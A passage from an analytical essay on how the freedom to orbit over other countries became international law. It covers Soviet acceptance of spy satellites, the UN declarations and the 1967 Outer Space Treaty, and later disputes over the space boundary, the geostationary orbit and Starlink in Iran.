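The Soviet Union did not announce that it now considered spy satellites lawful. The declaration required states to act in accordance with international law, so Moscow could still have argued that reconnaissance violated it. In 1964, a new Soviet draft on returning spacecraft no longer expressly excluded spy satellites, but it applied only to craft launched in accordance with the declaration, so Moscow could have used the same argument to exclude them. Soviet writers continued to call satellite reconnaissance espionage but no longer said that it broke international law.

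Even so, the Soviet Union's later silence about spy satellites is much better evidence of acceptance than other countries' silence about Sputnik in 1957. The Soviet Union knew what the satellites were doing, its own interests were at stake, and it had already shown it could object. It could hardly claim to be a persistent objector, since it stopped objecting after about three years. It also flew a growing number of spy satellites itself.

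Arms control then gave both governments a reason to protect satellite reconnaissance. On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side needed to know whether the other was complying, but the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its soil. Missile silos are large and do not move, so both sides could count them in satellite photographs.

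Both agreements allow each party to check compliance by "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covers photographic satellites, radars and other sensors. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. Neither text mentions satellites or espionage. According to the NRO's *NSAM 156 Committee*, American officials studied in 1972 what ratification would mean for their disclosure policy. The United States did not publicly acknowledge its photographic satellites until 1978.

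These agreements bound only two countries and protected only satellites used to check compliance with them. The parties also had to use those satellites in a manner consistent with generally recognised principles of international law, which neither agreement defines. But the same photograph of a missile field can verify a treaty and help to plan an attack, as Khrushchev had complained in 1960, and nobody on the ground can tell what a passing satellite's photographs are for. In practice, the promise to leave verification satellites alone therefore protected nearly all reconnaissance satellites.

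In *Legal Status of Double-Uses Satellite Systems*, Zhukov (2006) later proposed turning the bilateral agreements between Russia and the United States into broader, multilateral treaties, partly because of the threat of terrorism. These treaties would give immunity to every working satellite, civilian or military.

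## What did the United Nations and the 1967 treaty add, and who took part?

The Soviet government voted at the United Nations for the freedom to orbit while its diplomats were condemning spy satellites. Between 1959 and 1967, UN members went from a cautious remark about satellite launches to a treaty that gives every state the right to use outer space. In these texts governments stated what they thought the law was, which they had not done when Sputnik flew. But American and Soviet officials controlled most of the drafting, and many other governments had little chance to influence it.

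### A guarded finding in 1959

In December 1958 the General Assembly created a temporary committee of eighteen states to study the peaceful uses of outer space. The Soviet Union had first proposed a UN space agency and then a committee with different members. *Widening the horizons of outer space law* (Masson-Zwaan, 2023) reports that the American proposal won by 54 votes to 9, with 18 abstentions. The Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia then refused to take part. India and the United Arab Republic, a union of Egypt and Syria, also stayed away, presumably to avoid taking sides, so only thirteen states worked on the committee's report.

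The committee finished in June 1959 and put the freedom of outer space first among the legal problems it thought ready for early treatment. It found, in a passage Christol reprints, that during the IGY and afterwards countries throughout the world had "proceeded on the premise of the permissibility" of the satellite flights, whatever territory lay below. The committee believed that with this practice states "may have" begun "the recognition or establishment of a generally accepted rule" that outer space is in principle freely available to all.

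The committee hedged almost every part of this. It did not decide whether practice was confirming an existing rule or creating a new one. It made the freedom subject to "existing or future" law, so later agreements could restrict it, and noted that its mandate covered only peaceful uses. It still went further than Becker had a year earlier, because it also counted flights after the IGY.

Later in the report, however, the committee suggested that governments could make agreements about activities so close to the Earth, and so closely related to particular states, "as to call for their consent". Whether a flight was allowed could then depend on its height, path, mission and instruments. Such an agreement might have covered a low-orbiting satellite with a camera, but the Assembly did not take up the idea in its later declarations.

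The finding about countries "throughout the world" was also shaped by only a few countries. *The exclusive making of space law* (Van Eijk, 2025) found that the American delegation arrived with a draft report that already contained the main legal findings. A working group that included Britain, France, Mexico and Japan was set up to approve the draft and lasted twelve days. Iran and Australia objected that the draft claimed to speak for too many states. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had launched satellites by then, and the Soviet Union was boycotting the committee.

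Masson-Zwaan argues that the absent states objected to the committee's membership, not to the freedom of space, which no state challenged. This is convincing for the Soviet Union, which was flying satellites and proposed the same freedom in 1962. For India and the United Arab Republic, it is again inferred from their silence.

### The declarations of 1961 and 1963

On 20 December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1721, which Meeker later used to defend observation from space. The Assembly dropped the committee's qualifier "may have" and commended to states "for their guidance" the principle that outer space and celestial bodies are free for exploration and use by all and "not subject to national appropriation". In 1959 the committee had recorded the ban on appropriation only as a suggestion about celestial bodies. The Assembly also asked launching states to report their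 launches promptly for a public UN register, but it did not ask them to seek other governments' permission.

Masson-Zwaan writes that these principles came out of the first negotiations of the permanent committee, COPUOS. In Hand's account, however, the committee sent the Assembly a brief report that autumn listing only its officers and the states that had spoken. The United States then submitted the draft resolution with Australia, Canada and Italy, and persuaded every other member of the committee, including the Soviet Union, to co-sponsor it. Hand's account seems more reliable here, because he follows the documents step by step and the committee had first met less than a month before the vote.

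On 13 December 1963 the Assembly adopted Resolution 1962, which expanded the two principles of 1961 into nine. The most important addition for overflight specified that no state could appropriate outer space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. A state can refuse passage to foreign aircraft because it is sovereign over its airspace. Since no state can be sovereign in space, none has that power there. In 1958 Becker had left open the possibility that American activities in space could support a claim of sovereignty, but the United States gave that up by voting for the resolution.

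The declaration also required consultation rather than consent. The Soviet Union had wanted countries to obtain the agreement of others before doing anything that might hinder the peaceful use of space. The sixth principle instead required a state to consult before an activity that could cause harmful interference, but gave other states no right to stop it. The rule covered only interference with other states' peaceful activities in outer space, so a country with no such activities would not have to be consulted. That country could not refuse to let a satellite pass overhead, but if the satellite fell on it, the eighth principle made the launching state liable for the damage.

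The Assembly cannot normally make binding law for its members, and it declared only that states "should be guided" by the principles. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador, went further in a statement on 2 December 1963, which Hand quotes. He believed that the principles "reflect international law" as UN members accepted it, promised that the United States would respect them, and hoped that the conduct they recommended would "become the practice of all nations".

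That hope does not fit easily with the claim that the law already existed, probably because the principles were at different stages. States had been orbiting over one another for six years but had hardly any practice in returning foreign astronauts. For overflight, Stevenson's statement is much better evidence than the silence of 1957, because a government was publicly telling other governments what it believed the law to be, and the same government had declined to recognise any general rule in 1958.

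### How the treaty protects overflight without mentioning it

The Assembly approved the Outer Space Treaty on 19 December 1966. It opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October that year, according to *The Development of International Law and the Peaceful Uses for Outer Space* (Koroma, 2011). The treaty turned the declaration's principles into obligations for the states that joined it. In *The Crystallisation of General Assembly Space Declarations into Customary International Law*, Lee and Freeland (2003) matched each of the nine principles to an article of the treaty and found the provisions virtually identical.

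Article I makes outer space free for all states to explore and use, without discrimination and on an equal basis. It also requires them to do so "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". Article II repeats the ban on national appropriation, including by a claim of sovereignty. Article III requires states to follow international law, including the UN Charter, in the interest of peace and security.

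None of these articles mentions overflight, but the freedom to orbit over other countries follows from reading Articles I and II together. Article II rules out sovereignty in outer space, so states have no basis for demanding permission. Article I gives every state a right to use space. That right would be almost worthless if it depended on other countries' consent, since any satellite close to the Earth must pass over them.

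Article IV supports this reading. In it, the parties promised not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth. They would have had much less need for that promise if each state could already exclude foreign satellites from the space above it.

The argument assumes that a satellite in orbit is in outer space, a term the treaty does not define. Koroma attributes the lack of a definition to changing technology and to states' fear that a binding one would restrict their activities. Under Article III, a right to pass overhead does not make everything a satellite does lawful.

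### When did the rule become law?

The freedom has bound parties to the treaty since they joined. The date of the customary rule matters for states outside the treaty. Koroma counted 100 ratifications in 2011, when the United Nations had 193 members. The date also matters for a party that withdraws, which it can do on a year's notice, because it remains bound by customary law.

Manfred Lachs, a Polish lawyer who had chaired the legal subcommittee of COPUOS before becoming a judge of the International Court of Justice, gave the earliest date for the freedom to orbit. In 1969 the Court decided how West Germany should divide the North Sea bed with Denmark and the Netherlands, and Lachs dissented. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Lachs* (1969) uses space to show how quickly customary law can form. Lee and Freeland quote his statement that the first satellites had circled above other states, "yet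 the launching States sought no permission nor did the other States protest". In his view, this was how freedom of movement in space became law "within a remarkably short period of time".

The majority's judgment in the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969) set a stricter test. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a method of drawing boundaries from a 1958 convention, which West Germany had not ratified, had since become customary law. The Court accepted that a new rule can form in a short period. But practice during that period must be extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests are specially affected, and it must show a general recognition that a legal rule is involved. The Court found that the boundary method had not met this test.

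State practice was more uniform on orbital overflight than on the boundary method. Launching states never asked for permission, and no government is known to have demanded that they do so. It is harder to show from the first flights alone that states recognised a legal rule. Lachs inferred a rule directly from the absence of protest, although Becker had publicly denied that the same silence established one. Lachs also left out the resolutions of 1961 and 1963, which are better evidence for his conclusion than the silence. He was giving an example in a case about the seabed, so nobody had argued the point before the Court.

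Bin Cheng's 1965 article, *United Nations Resolutions on Outer Space: "Instant" International Customary Law?*, is famous for suggesting that custom can form at once. As *Some considerations regarding "'Instant' International Customary Law", fifty years later* (Mejía-Lemos, 2015) explains, the usual view is that custom needs both state practice and opinio juris, the belief that a rule is law, but Cheng argued that it consists of opinio juris alone. On that view, a rule can exist as soon as states share this belief, before any practice has built up. A General Assembly resolution has no binding force of its own, but it can be evidence that states share the belief.

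Cheng nevertheless concluded that the space resolutions were not legally binding on member states, so his answer to the question in his title was no, at least for these resolutions. He called their contents "non-binding standards" and thought their language left members free to deny that the principles bound them. In another article that year, he wrote that the ban on appropriating celestial bodies "may in time" become customary law if UN members, including both superpowers, upheld it. Later writers mostly remember his theory of instant custom. Freeland and Yun (2020), in *Rules of the "Space Road"*, note that lawyers credit him with the idea that space law can include such custom.

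The American lawyer Louis Sohn, whom Lee and Freeland also quote, claimed more for such resolutions. He thought UN declarations could "actually establish new rules of international law binding upon all States". Stephen Schwebel, then a deputy legal adviser at the State Department, regarded resolutions as recommendations, but allowed that one could be evidence of customary law in the exceptional case where its authors meant it to declare the law, all members supported it and states followed it in practice.

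Critics of instant custom mainly object that it leaves out state practice. Krivokapić, in *On the Issue of So-Called "Instant" Customs in International Law*, considers the idea tempting but contrary to the nature of custom. The British judge Robert Jennings called it "the ultimate contradiction in terms". Mejía-Lemos thinks that speed is secondary and that Cheng's real mistake was to require only one element, which does not match how states and courts identify custom. This seems right, because a government can easily vote for a rule, but its practice shows whether it will accept the consequences. If votes alone could make custom, it would also be hard to tell a government's view of the law from its support for a political goal.

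The freedom of orbital overflight can be explained without Cheng's theory, because there had been plenty of practice by 1963. Evidence of what states believed was missing in 1957, but the unanimous vote of 1961, the declaration of 1963 and Stevenson's statement largely supplied it. Koroma denies that the declaration established binding norms, while Lee and Freeland think the freedom of movement in space may already have been custom when the Assembly adopted the declaration. Both views can be right, since a non-binding document can still record a rule that binds states for other reasons. December 1963 is therefore the safest date for a customary freedom of overflight, though there is a reasonable case for 1961.

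### Who was in the room?

This date depends on treating UN votes as the considered views of the governments that cast them. Van Eijk questions this, using the official UN record and digitised documents from eighteen archives in the UN system, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and India. According to van Eijk, the making of space law largely excluded the newly independent and poorer countries then known as the Third World, although space lawyers often describe it as unusually inclusive because COPUOS worked by consensus and the Assembly approved the treaty unanimously.

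The committee grew from 18 members to 24 in 1959, when it became permanent, and to 28 in 1961, then stayed that size until 1974. The American and Soviet governments negotiated the membership lists, although the United States let Latin American countries choose three members from among themselves. Western officials said they chose states for their scientific capacity and sometimes cited participation in the IGY, but 80 per cent of UN members had participated.

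Communist China could not take part because the government on Taiwan held China's UN seat. Van Eijk considers this one of the advantages Washington saw in making space law at the United Nations. In 1959 the United States also refused to support candidates for the committee if they had voted to seat Beijing, and the Soviet Union refused to support those that had voted against it. China's absence mattered because it was already planning its own satellite.

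The African members joined in December 1961 after a hurried selection. Nigeria was keen to join, but the Soviet Union vetoed it less than 36 hours before the vote. Sierra Leone replaced it, and the name had to be changed by hand on draft resolutions already printed. Britain and the United States approached Ghana only hours before the vote. It declined, and Morocco joined instead. France consulted its former colonies, which reportedly chose Chad.

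Being a member of COPUOS did not guarantee a say in its decisions. According to a 1962 United Nations report, the members had agreed to try to reach decisions without voting. The chairman, Franz Matsch of Austria, announced this agreement on 19 March 1962. In practice, the chairman treated a proposal as accepted "unless I hear any objection", so a delegation that was absent, had not received the document or could not read it counted as agreeing. In 1964 the committee approved its annual report before there was a French or Spanish translation, despite objections from France and Mexico. Chad, Morocco and several other members also worked in French.

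Chad spoke only twice in the committee and its legal subcommittee during the decade, and missed more of the subcommittee's meetings than it attended. Its ambassador, Adam Malick Sow, also represented his country in Washington. In June 1962 he was Chad's only delegate at a meeting of space scientists in Geneva, and he left two weeks early to prepare for the General Assembly. Sierra Leone took an active part in 1962 and 1963, but then missed nearly all of the legal subcommittee's meetings in 1964, five of sixteen in 1965, and half in 1966, when the subcommittee was working on the treaty.

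Chad took almost no part in the negotiations. Van Eijk says it was absent throughout 1966, but a British report quoted in the article's notes describes it as "only occasionally represented" that summer.

The American and Soviet governments often agreed between themselves to hold meetings at short notice. In June 1966 they agreed to hold a session in Geneva three weeks later. The UN did not pay delegates' travel costs. Black diplomats in the United States also faced racial segregation. Restaurants on the road between Washington and New York refused to serve them, and in 1961 only 5 per cent of available rental homes in Washington were open to them, which made it harder to maintain a staff. Some delegates depended on the American mission for help with housing and safety while it was also seeking their votes, though Van Eijk does not claim that American officials deliberately exploited the situation.

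### Did consensus give small states a veto?

Van Eijk also presents the opposing view, which is common among space lawyers. Nandasiri Jasentuliyana, a former chairman of COPUOS, said that consensus let small and developing countries take part in making space law. Lyall and Larsen argue in a standard textbook that the space powers cannot get what they want from the committee without the consent of the others. In theory, any member could have blocked the declaration or the treaty by objecting.

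The record partly supports this. In July 1966 the State Department advised its delegation to accept a Soviet sentence on harmful contamination, partly because it would reassure non-aligned countries. The congressional researcher Eilene Galloway remembered that when the Indian delegate disagreed with both superpowers, "we had to attend to his concerns". India wanted space free of all military activity and binding precautions against pollution. But in 1963 it got only a mild reference to peaceful purposes in the preamble, and the superpowers removed the wording about the environment.

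The superpowers had also agreed in November 1963 to oppose any amendment from a "publicity-seeking neutral". In July 1966 the Indian delegate, Krishna Rao, brought a complete draft treaty to the committee, but the Lebanese delegate persuaded him not to submit it because it might upset American and Soviet cooperation. Van Eijk argues that a poorer country could hardly risk losing trade or aid by forcing a vote over space.

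The boycotts suggest that the veto was not equal. The permanent committee did not meet for almost two years while the Soviet Union stayed away, and American diplomats spent much of 1960 trying to persuade the Soviets to attend. The work continued, however, when Chad and Sierra Leone were absent. Consensus seems to have given a real veto to the two space powers, some bargaining power to a persistent critic such as India, and very little power to a delegation that could not attend.

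All UN members could vote in the General Assembly, but they had little time to study the treaty. *The New York Times* printed the text on 9 December 1966, before the UN Secretariat had a copy. The Assembly's First Committee received it on 15 December and approved it the next day, and the full Assembly approved it three days later. Governments could then take as long as they liked to decide whether to sign and ratify it. Ratification is therefore much stronger evidence of consent than the Assembly's vote, which is in turn stronger evidence than silence in COPUOS.

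Van Eijk's evidence weakens the claim that the declaration and treaty express what all states wanted from space law, but it does not show that a more open process would have rejected the freedom of overflight. The Indian proposals that the superpowers resisted concerned weapons and pollution, so exclusion probably affected the conditions attached to the freedom more than the freedom itself. President William Tubman of Liberia came closest to questioning it when he proposed in December 1966 that states refrain, for perhaps five years, from any space experiment "not specifically accepted in advance by international agreement". Liberia was not on the committee, and Tubman did not know when he spoke that the treaty was already written.

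The study also does little to explain why governments were silent in 1957, because it examines lawmaking at the United Nations and not how foreign ministries responded to Sputnik. Apart from the Indian records, the national archives it uses are those of the United States and its close allies. In the notes, Van Eijk cites a Colombian speech about space in the First Committee on 16 October 1957, twelve days after the launch, but does not describe what the delegate said. Chad and Sierra Leone had no foreign ministries in October 1957. They became independent in 1960 and 1961, so any protest on their behalf would have had to come from France or Britain.

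## What did the silence leave unsettled?

States accepted that a satellite in orbit is in outer space, where no country can refuse it passage, but they have never agreed where outer space begins. They also left open whether a spacecraft may cross foreign airspace on its way up or down, and what a satellite may do to the countries it passes over. Where governments have since dealt with these questions, they have sometimes restricted what spacecraft may do.

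### Where does outer space begin?

The legal subcommittee of COPUOS has had the boundary on its agenda for sixty years. UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026) lists an anniversary event organised by Brazil and Mexico for 17 April 2026. Most proposals are fairly close together. Koroma reports that some state practice and leading legal writers put the boundary at about 80 to 110 km above sea level. The lower figure is near the height where wings stop providing useful lift. Several national laws use 100 km, and 110 km comes from a Soviet proposal that Russia still supports.

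A transcript of the April 2026 debate, the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, shows that governments remain far apart on where outer space begins. Russia wanted a binding treaty to set the boundary no higher than 110 km. The United States replied that a definition would be an "unnecessary theoretical exercise" and that no real problem had arisen in more than fifty years without one. Its aviation regulator had licensed over 1,000 commercial launches and re-entries in that time. France thought science could not fix an exact height, and Canada worried that a line drawn today would not suit future technology.

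Canada supported this with examples of very low orbits. Most satellites stay above 200 km, but an American Gambit reconnaissance satellite spent about a month in an orbit with a low point between 125 and 135 km, or 112 km according to some reports. A Chinese satellite kept a nearly circular orbit at 124 km. Other objects have come down to 80 or 90 km at the lowest part of a long elliptical orbit, or shortly before re-entry. Engineers are developing electric thrusters that collect the thin air as propellant and could keep a satellite in a lower orbit than is now practical.

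These examples are a stronger argument against a high boundary than against having one at all, because every sustained orbit Canada mentioned would still be in outer space if the boundary were at 100 km. Craft that spend only minutes near the boundary, such as suborbital tourist flights, are harder cases, and they worried several of the governments that wanted a definition. Mexico feared that operators would exploit the ambiguity, and Brazil warned that countries were filling the gap with conflicting national laws. Indonesia passed a law in 2025 that sets an upper limit on its airspace. The American and Pakistani delegates reserved their positions by denying that such national definitions are evidence of international law.

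A decision does not seem close. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Legal Subcommittee on its sixty-fourth session* (2025), the working group on the boundary was not ready to make any new decisions and would not meet again until 2027. Some delegations wanted to drop the subject. The United States suggested suspending it in 2026, while the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, wanted to keep it.

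### On the way up and down

Every spacecraft has to pass through the air at least once. Wherever the boundary between airspace and outer space lies, the airspace belongs to the state underneath, and neither the Chicago Convention nor the Outer Space Treaty gives spacecraft a right to pass through that airspace.

Launches seldom raise the problem, because most launch sites are on coasts or inside very large countries, and the rocket is usually above the air before it reaches another state. Israel avoids its eastern neighbours by launching west over the Mediterranean. This takes extra fuel, because the ground there moves east at about 390 metres per second as the Earth turns. A rocket going west must gain about 780 metres per second more than one going east, or a tenth of orbital speed. Israel probably worries more about debris, or about a neighbour mistaking the rocket for a missile, than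 about air law.

Re-entry is harder to keep within one country because spacecraft come down at a shallow angle. At an average of two degrees, a spacecraft travels about 2,900 km across the ground while losing 100 km of height (100 / tan 2° = 2,864). The Soviet proposal dealt with this by combining the boundary with a right for any state's space objects to fly over other countries on their way to and from orbit. In the 1996 UN questionnaire, several governments denied that past re-entries had created such a right.

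France and Canada prefer the functional approach, in which the rules depend on a craft's purpose rather than its height. Treaties already work this way to some extent, since a state's liability for damage caused by its space objects has no altitude limit. But this approach settles only which rules the operator must follow, not whether the country below may refuse passage, a question governments have so far mostly avoided.

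### The balloon of 2023

The old rule that foreign craft need permission to fly over a country still applies well below any proposed boundary with space. On 28 January 2023 a Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska. It crossed western Canada and then the continental United States at about 60,000 feet (18 km), and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

The United States said the flight violated its sovereignty and international law. China answered that the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, and that winds had blown it off course. It expressed regret for the unintended entry and pleaded force majeure, a legal excuse for events a state cannot control. Washington had offered much the same excuses for its own balloons in 1956, but China did not repeat Dulles's argument that the ownership of the upper air was disputable.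 It protested against the shooting-down as an overreaction but claimed no right to fly there. By pleading an accident, China more or less accepted that a deliberate flight would have been unlawful.

When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, American defence officials said it could collect little beyond what China could probably get from satellites in low orbit. Chinese satellites were passing over the same military bases, and the United States did not protest. The legal difference therefore came from the height of the camera, since the pictures might have been much the same.

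### The claim to the geostationary orbit

The most serious later challenge to the freedom of space concerned a single orbit, the one in which a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and stays over one point on the equator. The formula that gives Sputnik's period also gives the size of this orbit, if one solves it for distance:

a = ∛(μT²/4π²)

When T is 1,436 minutes, or 86,160 seconds, a is about 42,160 km, measured from the Earth's centre. This puts the orbit roughly 35,800 km above the equator, in the ring called the geostationary orbit. The ring is valuable because a fixed dish on the ground can stay pointed at a satellite there. Room is limited because satellites that are too close together on the same frequencies interfere with each other.

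Colombia told a General Assembly committee in 1975 that the part of the ring above its territory was a national resource under its sovereignty, according to *SPS International Agreements*, a study of the law on solar power satellites. In December 1976 Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire made the same claim together in the *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries*, known as the Bogotá Declaration after the city where they met. JAXA, the Japanese space agency, publishes the text. Brazil's delegate signed as an observer, as the signature page in *SPS International Agreements* shows, although some lists include Brazil among the countries making the claim.

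The seven governments argued that the ring exists only because of the Earth's gravity and so is not part of outer space. They relied on UN resolutions about each country's sovereignty over its natural resources. They also noted that the Outer Space Treaty does not define outer space, and concluded that its ban on national appropriation did not apply to the ring. In their view, industrialised countries had drafted the treaty for their own benefit when developing countries lacked scientific advice. They said that anyone keeping a satellite above one of their countries would need that country's permission, and that the satellites already there had acquired no rights.

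Van Eijk's research suggests that their complaint about the drafting had some basis, but their legal argument was poor. All orbits around the Earth depend on its gravity, including those the declaration left free. The lack of an agreed boundary between airspace and outer space did not help their case much either, because a place far from an uncertain border can still be clearly on one side of it. The geostationary ring is more than 300 times as high as the highest boundary usually proposed.

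The claim also came late. The first geostationary satellite had gone up in 1964, and the states that had already ratified the treaty had agreed that nobody could own any part of outer space. When the equatorial states entered a reservation at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite positions, the space powers and other parties to the treaty "vigorously rejected" their claims, in the words of *SPS International Agreements*. The equatorial states had no means of removing a satellite, and operators continued to use the geostationary orbit without asking them.

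The declaration's signatories did not object to the "free orbital transit" of satellites that complied with the telecommunications convention and were only passing over. JAXA's text distinguishes this from placing a satellite permanently above a country. Even governments that rejected much of the 1967 settlement therefore accepted in writing, with one condition, the freedom to orbit over other countries that states had left unstated after Sputnik.

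The equatorial states did better once they stopped insisting on ownership of the geostationary orbit and asked for a fair share of it. In 1985 transport and communications ministers from the Andean countries prepared for an ITU conference with a resolution, which Colombia circulated as the United Nations document *Equitable use of the radio-frequency spectrum and the geostationary orbit*. In it, the ministers asked for equitable use and accused the industrialised countries of an "acquisitive" attitude. In 1988 the ITU adopted a plan that, for certain frequencies, reserved at least one position for every member. The ITU's constitution now also refers to the "geographical situation of particular countries". It is hard to establish how much of this the declaration achieved, since many developing countries away from the equator wanted the same thing.

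Oberst (2002), in *Equitable Access To Space*, thought nobody had taken the sovereignty claim seriously but considered Colombia's later proposals on access a real challenge to the system. In 2015, seventeen states, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, still took the precaution of answering a Colombian statement at an ITU conference. They refused to recognise the Bogotá claims and denied that the phrase about geography gave anyone preferential rights.

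Countries still disagree about how to share orbital positions fairly. In the 2026 debate, the United States and South Africa agreed that even repeated use of a position could never turn into ownership. Pakistan complained that the ITU's first-come, first-served rule nevertheless shut developing countries out and let richer ones keep positions indefinitely.

### Photographs and television

By the 1970s satellites were surveying crops and minerals in foreign countries, and engineers expected them to broadcast television directly to foreign homes soon. Both uses depended on the same freedom to orbit. The General Assembly adopted a set of principles for each, and gave the countries below much more say over broadcasting than over surveying.

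Argentina and Brazil had wanted to require a country's consent before anyone surveyed its natural resources from space. The remote sensing principles, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in December 1986, do not require this consent. A surveyed country can ask for consultations and is entitled to the data on reasonable terms, but it cannot forbid the survey or stop the sale of the pictures. The principles cover only sensing for natural resources, land use and the environment, so governments did not approve spy satellites by adopting them. But their adoption shows that most governments no longer treated observation from orbit as needing permission.

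Under the broadcasting principles of December 1982, a state that plans a television service for another country must notify that country and consult it if asked. The service may begin only under agreements or arrangements that comply with ITU rules. This comes close to requiring consent, and it reflects many governments' fear of foreign propaganda. Western governments objected that such a requirement would allow censorship. The vote was 107 to 13, with 13 abstentions, and the United States, Britain, Japan and West Germany were among the 13 against.

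Koroma describes both sets as non-binding. The broadcasting principles are also poor evidence of customary law, because several of the states best able to run such services voted against them. Still, the vote suggests that accepting satellites overhead did not mean accepting whatever they might do, since more than a hundred governments had lived with satellites for twenty-five years and still thought they could restrict a new use. The two results probably also differ for a practical reason. A satellite can photograph a country without anything from the ground, but a broadcaster needs an audience there with receivers, which the government can regulate.

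### Satellite internet without a licence

The clearest current dispute concerns Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Its customers use small terminals that transmit to the satellites as well as receive, so each terminal is a radio station on national territory. Under the ITU's Radio Regulations, it needs a licence from the government there. Iran has not licensed them, but people there use the terminals anyway, partly to get around state control of the internet.

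The ITU's Radio Regulations Board has dealt with Iran's complaints about Starlink since March 2023, and its decisions appear in the ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*. Iran told the Board that it could not find all the terminals, because they are small and portable and the country is large and mountainous. It wanted SpaceX to switch them off. The complaint was mainly against Norway, which had registered the satellite system with the ITU, although the United States was also involved.

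Norway first replied that checking the location of every terminal in the world was not feasible. The Board was unconvinced, because Starlink had disabled terminals in other countries and had recently shut down more than 2,500 in one area. Norway then argued that no rule explicitly required it to make Starlink do the same in Iran. The Board accepted that operators need not track every terminal or leave a country out of their coverage. But it held that once a government reports unauthorised transmissions, the operator must do what it can to stop them, even if that government cannot locate the terminals.

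At its first meeting of 2026, the Board found that Norway had not met its obligations. It also concluded that it had no power to suspend the system's frequencies. The United States maintained that the Board was exceeding its mandate, and the Board decided to report the problem to the ITU's radio conference in 2027.

The dispute became more heated during protests in Iran that winter. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes a letter to the ITU in which an Iranian official named Bahraini claimed that "terrorist groups" had used Starlink to coordinate sabotage. Opponents of Iran's government can reasonably answer that the government wants the terminals off so that protesters cannot communicate. Western governments raised a similar objection to the broadcasting principles in 1982. However, the licensing rule applies equally to all states, whatever their motives.

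The Board recorded that Iran's request concerned only the terminals and did not extend to removing Iran from the service area. Iran has not asked the Board to keep the satellites from passing overhead. It did object formally and repeatedly while the practice was still new, which no government is known to have done about Sputnik. Its objections won a favourable ruling but little practical help. De Selding (2026) contrasted Iran's more than two years of failure with Uganda, where illegal terminals were shut off within 24 hours. In June 2026 Iran sent the Board another complaint, ITU's *Submission by the Administration of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

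## Has tolerated conduct been forbidden later?

Governments have several times forbidden or restricted conduct they once tolerated, and their earlier silence did little to prevent this. They closed their skies to foreign aircraft during the First World War, and in 1963 more than a hundred signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Since 2022 many have tried to end missile tests that blow up satellites, with less success. But governments did not protest when the United States claimed its continental shelf in 1945, and the claim became lasting law, as the freedom to orbit did. The main difference between these cases seems to be how much powerful states would have lost by giving the conduct up.

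### Flight across borders before 1914

Balloonists and early pilots often crossed European frontiers without asking permission. *An Historical Survey of International Air Law before the Second World War*, by Sand, de Sousa Freitas and Pratt, counts at least ten German balloons that landed in France in 1908, carrying more than 25 aviators, most of them German officers. When Louis Blériot flew across the Channel in July 1909, he did not consider whether he could lawfully enter England.

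The French government feared an incident. It began charging customs duty on foreign balloons in March 1909 and invited the European powers to a conference in Paris the next year. Nineteen states drafted a convention of 55 articles there but never signed it. They disagreed about whether a government that restricted flying had to restrict its own aircraft in the same way as foreign ones. They disagreed much less about who controlled the air. Cooper later saw the conference as the first sign of general agreement that the usable space above a country is part of its territory.

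Russia had never really tolerated the flights. Its frontier guards shot down a German balloon in August 1904, although it was outside Russian territory. In August 1910 they fired at balloonists who had crossed the border. After several incidents on their own frontier, France and Germany exchanged letters in July 1913 that set conditions for entry and created prohibited zones. Frequent crossings had begun only a few years earlier, so governments had started to restrict them quite quickly, even before the war.

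The Netherlands closed its airspace on 3 August 1914 and later shot down foreign aircraft that ignored the ban. Switzerland followed on 8 August, and the belligerents did not contest its decision. Britain apologised for violating Swiss airspace that year, but added that it was not recognising "the existence of an air sovereignty". No government is known to have made a similar reservation about Sputnik. The British flying corps grew from about 150 aircraft in August 1914 to 22,000 in November 1918. After four years of bombing and aerial photography, Britain dropped its reservation and accepted full sovereignty over the air in the Paris Convention of 1919, and the earlier flights gave no one a right to continue.

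### Nuclear tests in the atmosphere

The first nuclear explosion took place in New Mexico in July 1945, and few governments objected to the tests of the next eight years. Opposition grew after 1 March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific exploded with far more force than its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. In April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. One of the boat's crew died in September. The United States paid Japan two million dollars in 1955 but did not accept legal liability. That year the American lawyers Myres McDougal and Norbert Schlei defended the hydrogen bomb tests as lawful security measures.

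Protest alone did not end the tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed. In August 1963 the three powers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. By then they could test underground, so the ban restricted their weapons programmes fairly little. Each side could also detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance by collecting radioactive particles and recording pressure waves. Underground tests were harder to identify because they could be mistaken for earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would not accept as many inspections as the United States wanted, so the parties left those tests out of the ban.

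The treaty bound only the states that joined it. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. The next year, the court held that France had already bound itself by publicly announcing that it would stop, and did not decide whether atmospheric testing was unlawful. The testing powers that joined the treaty were able to prohibit the practice among themselves by agreement, without settling that question and after eighteen years of testing.

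### Missiles that destroy satellites

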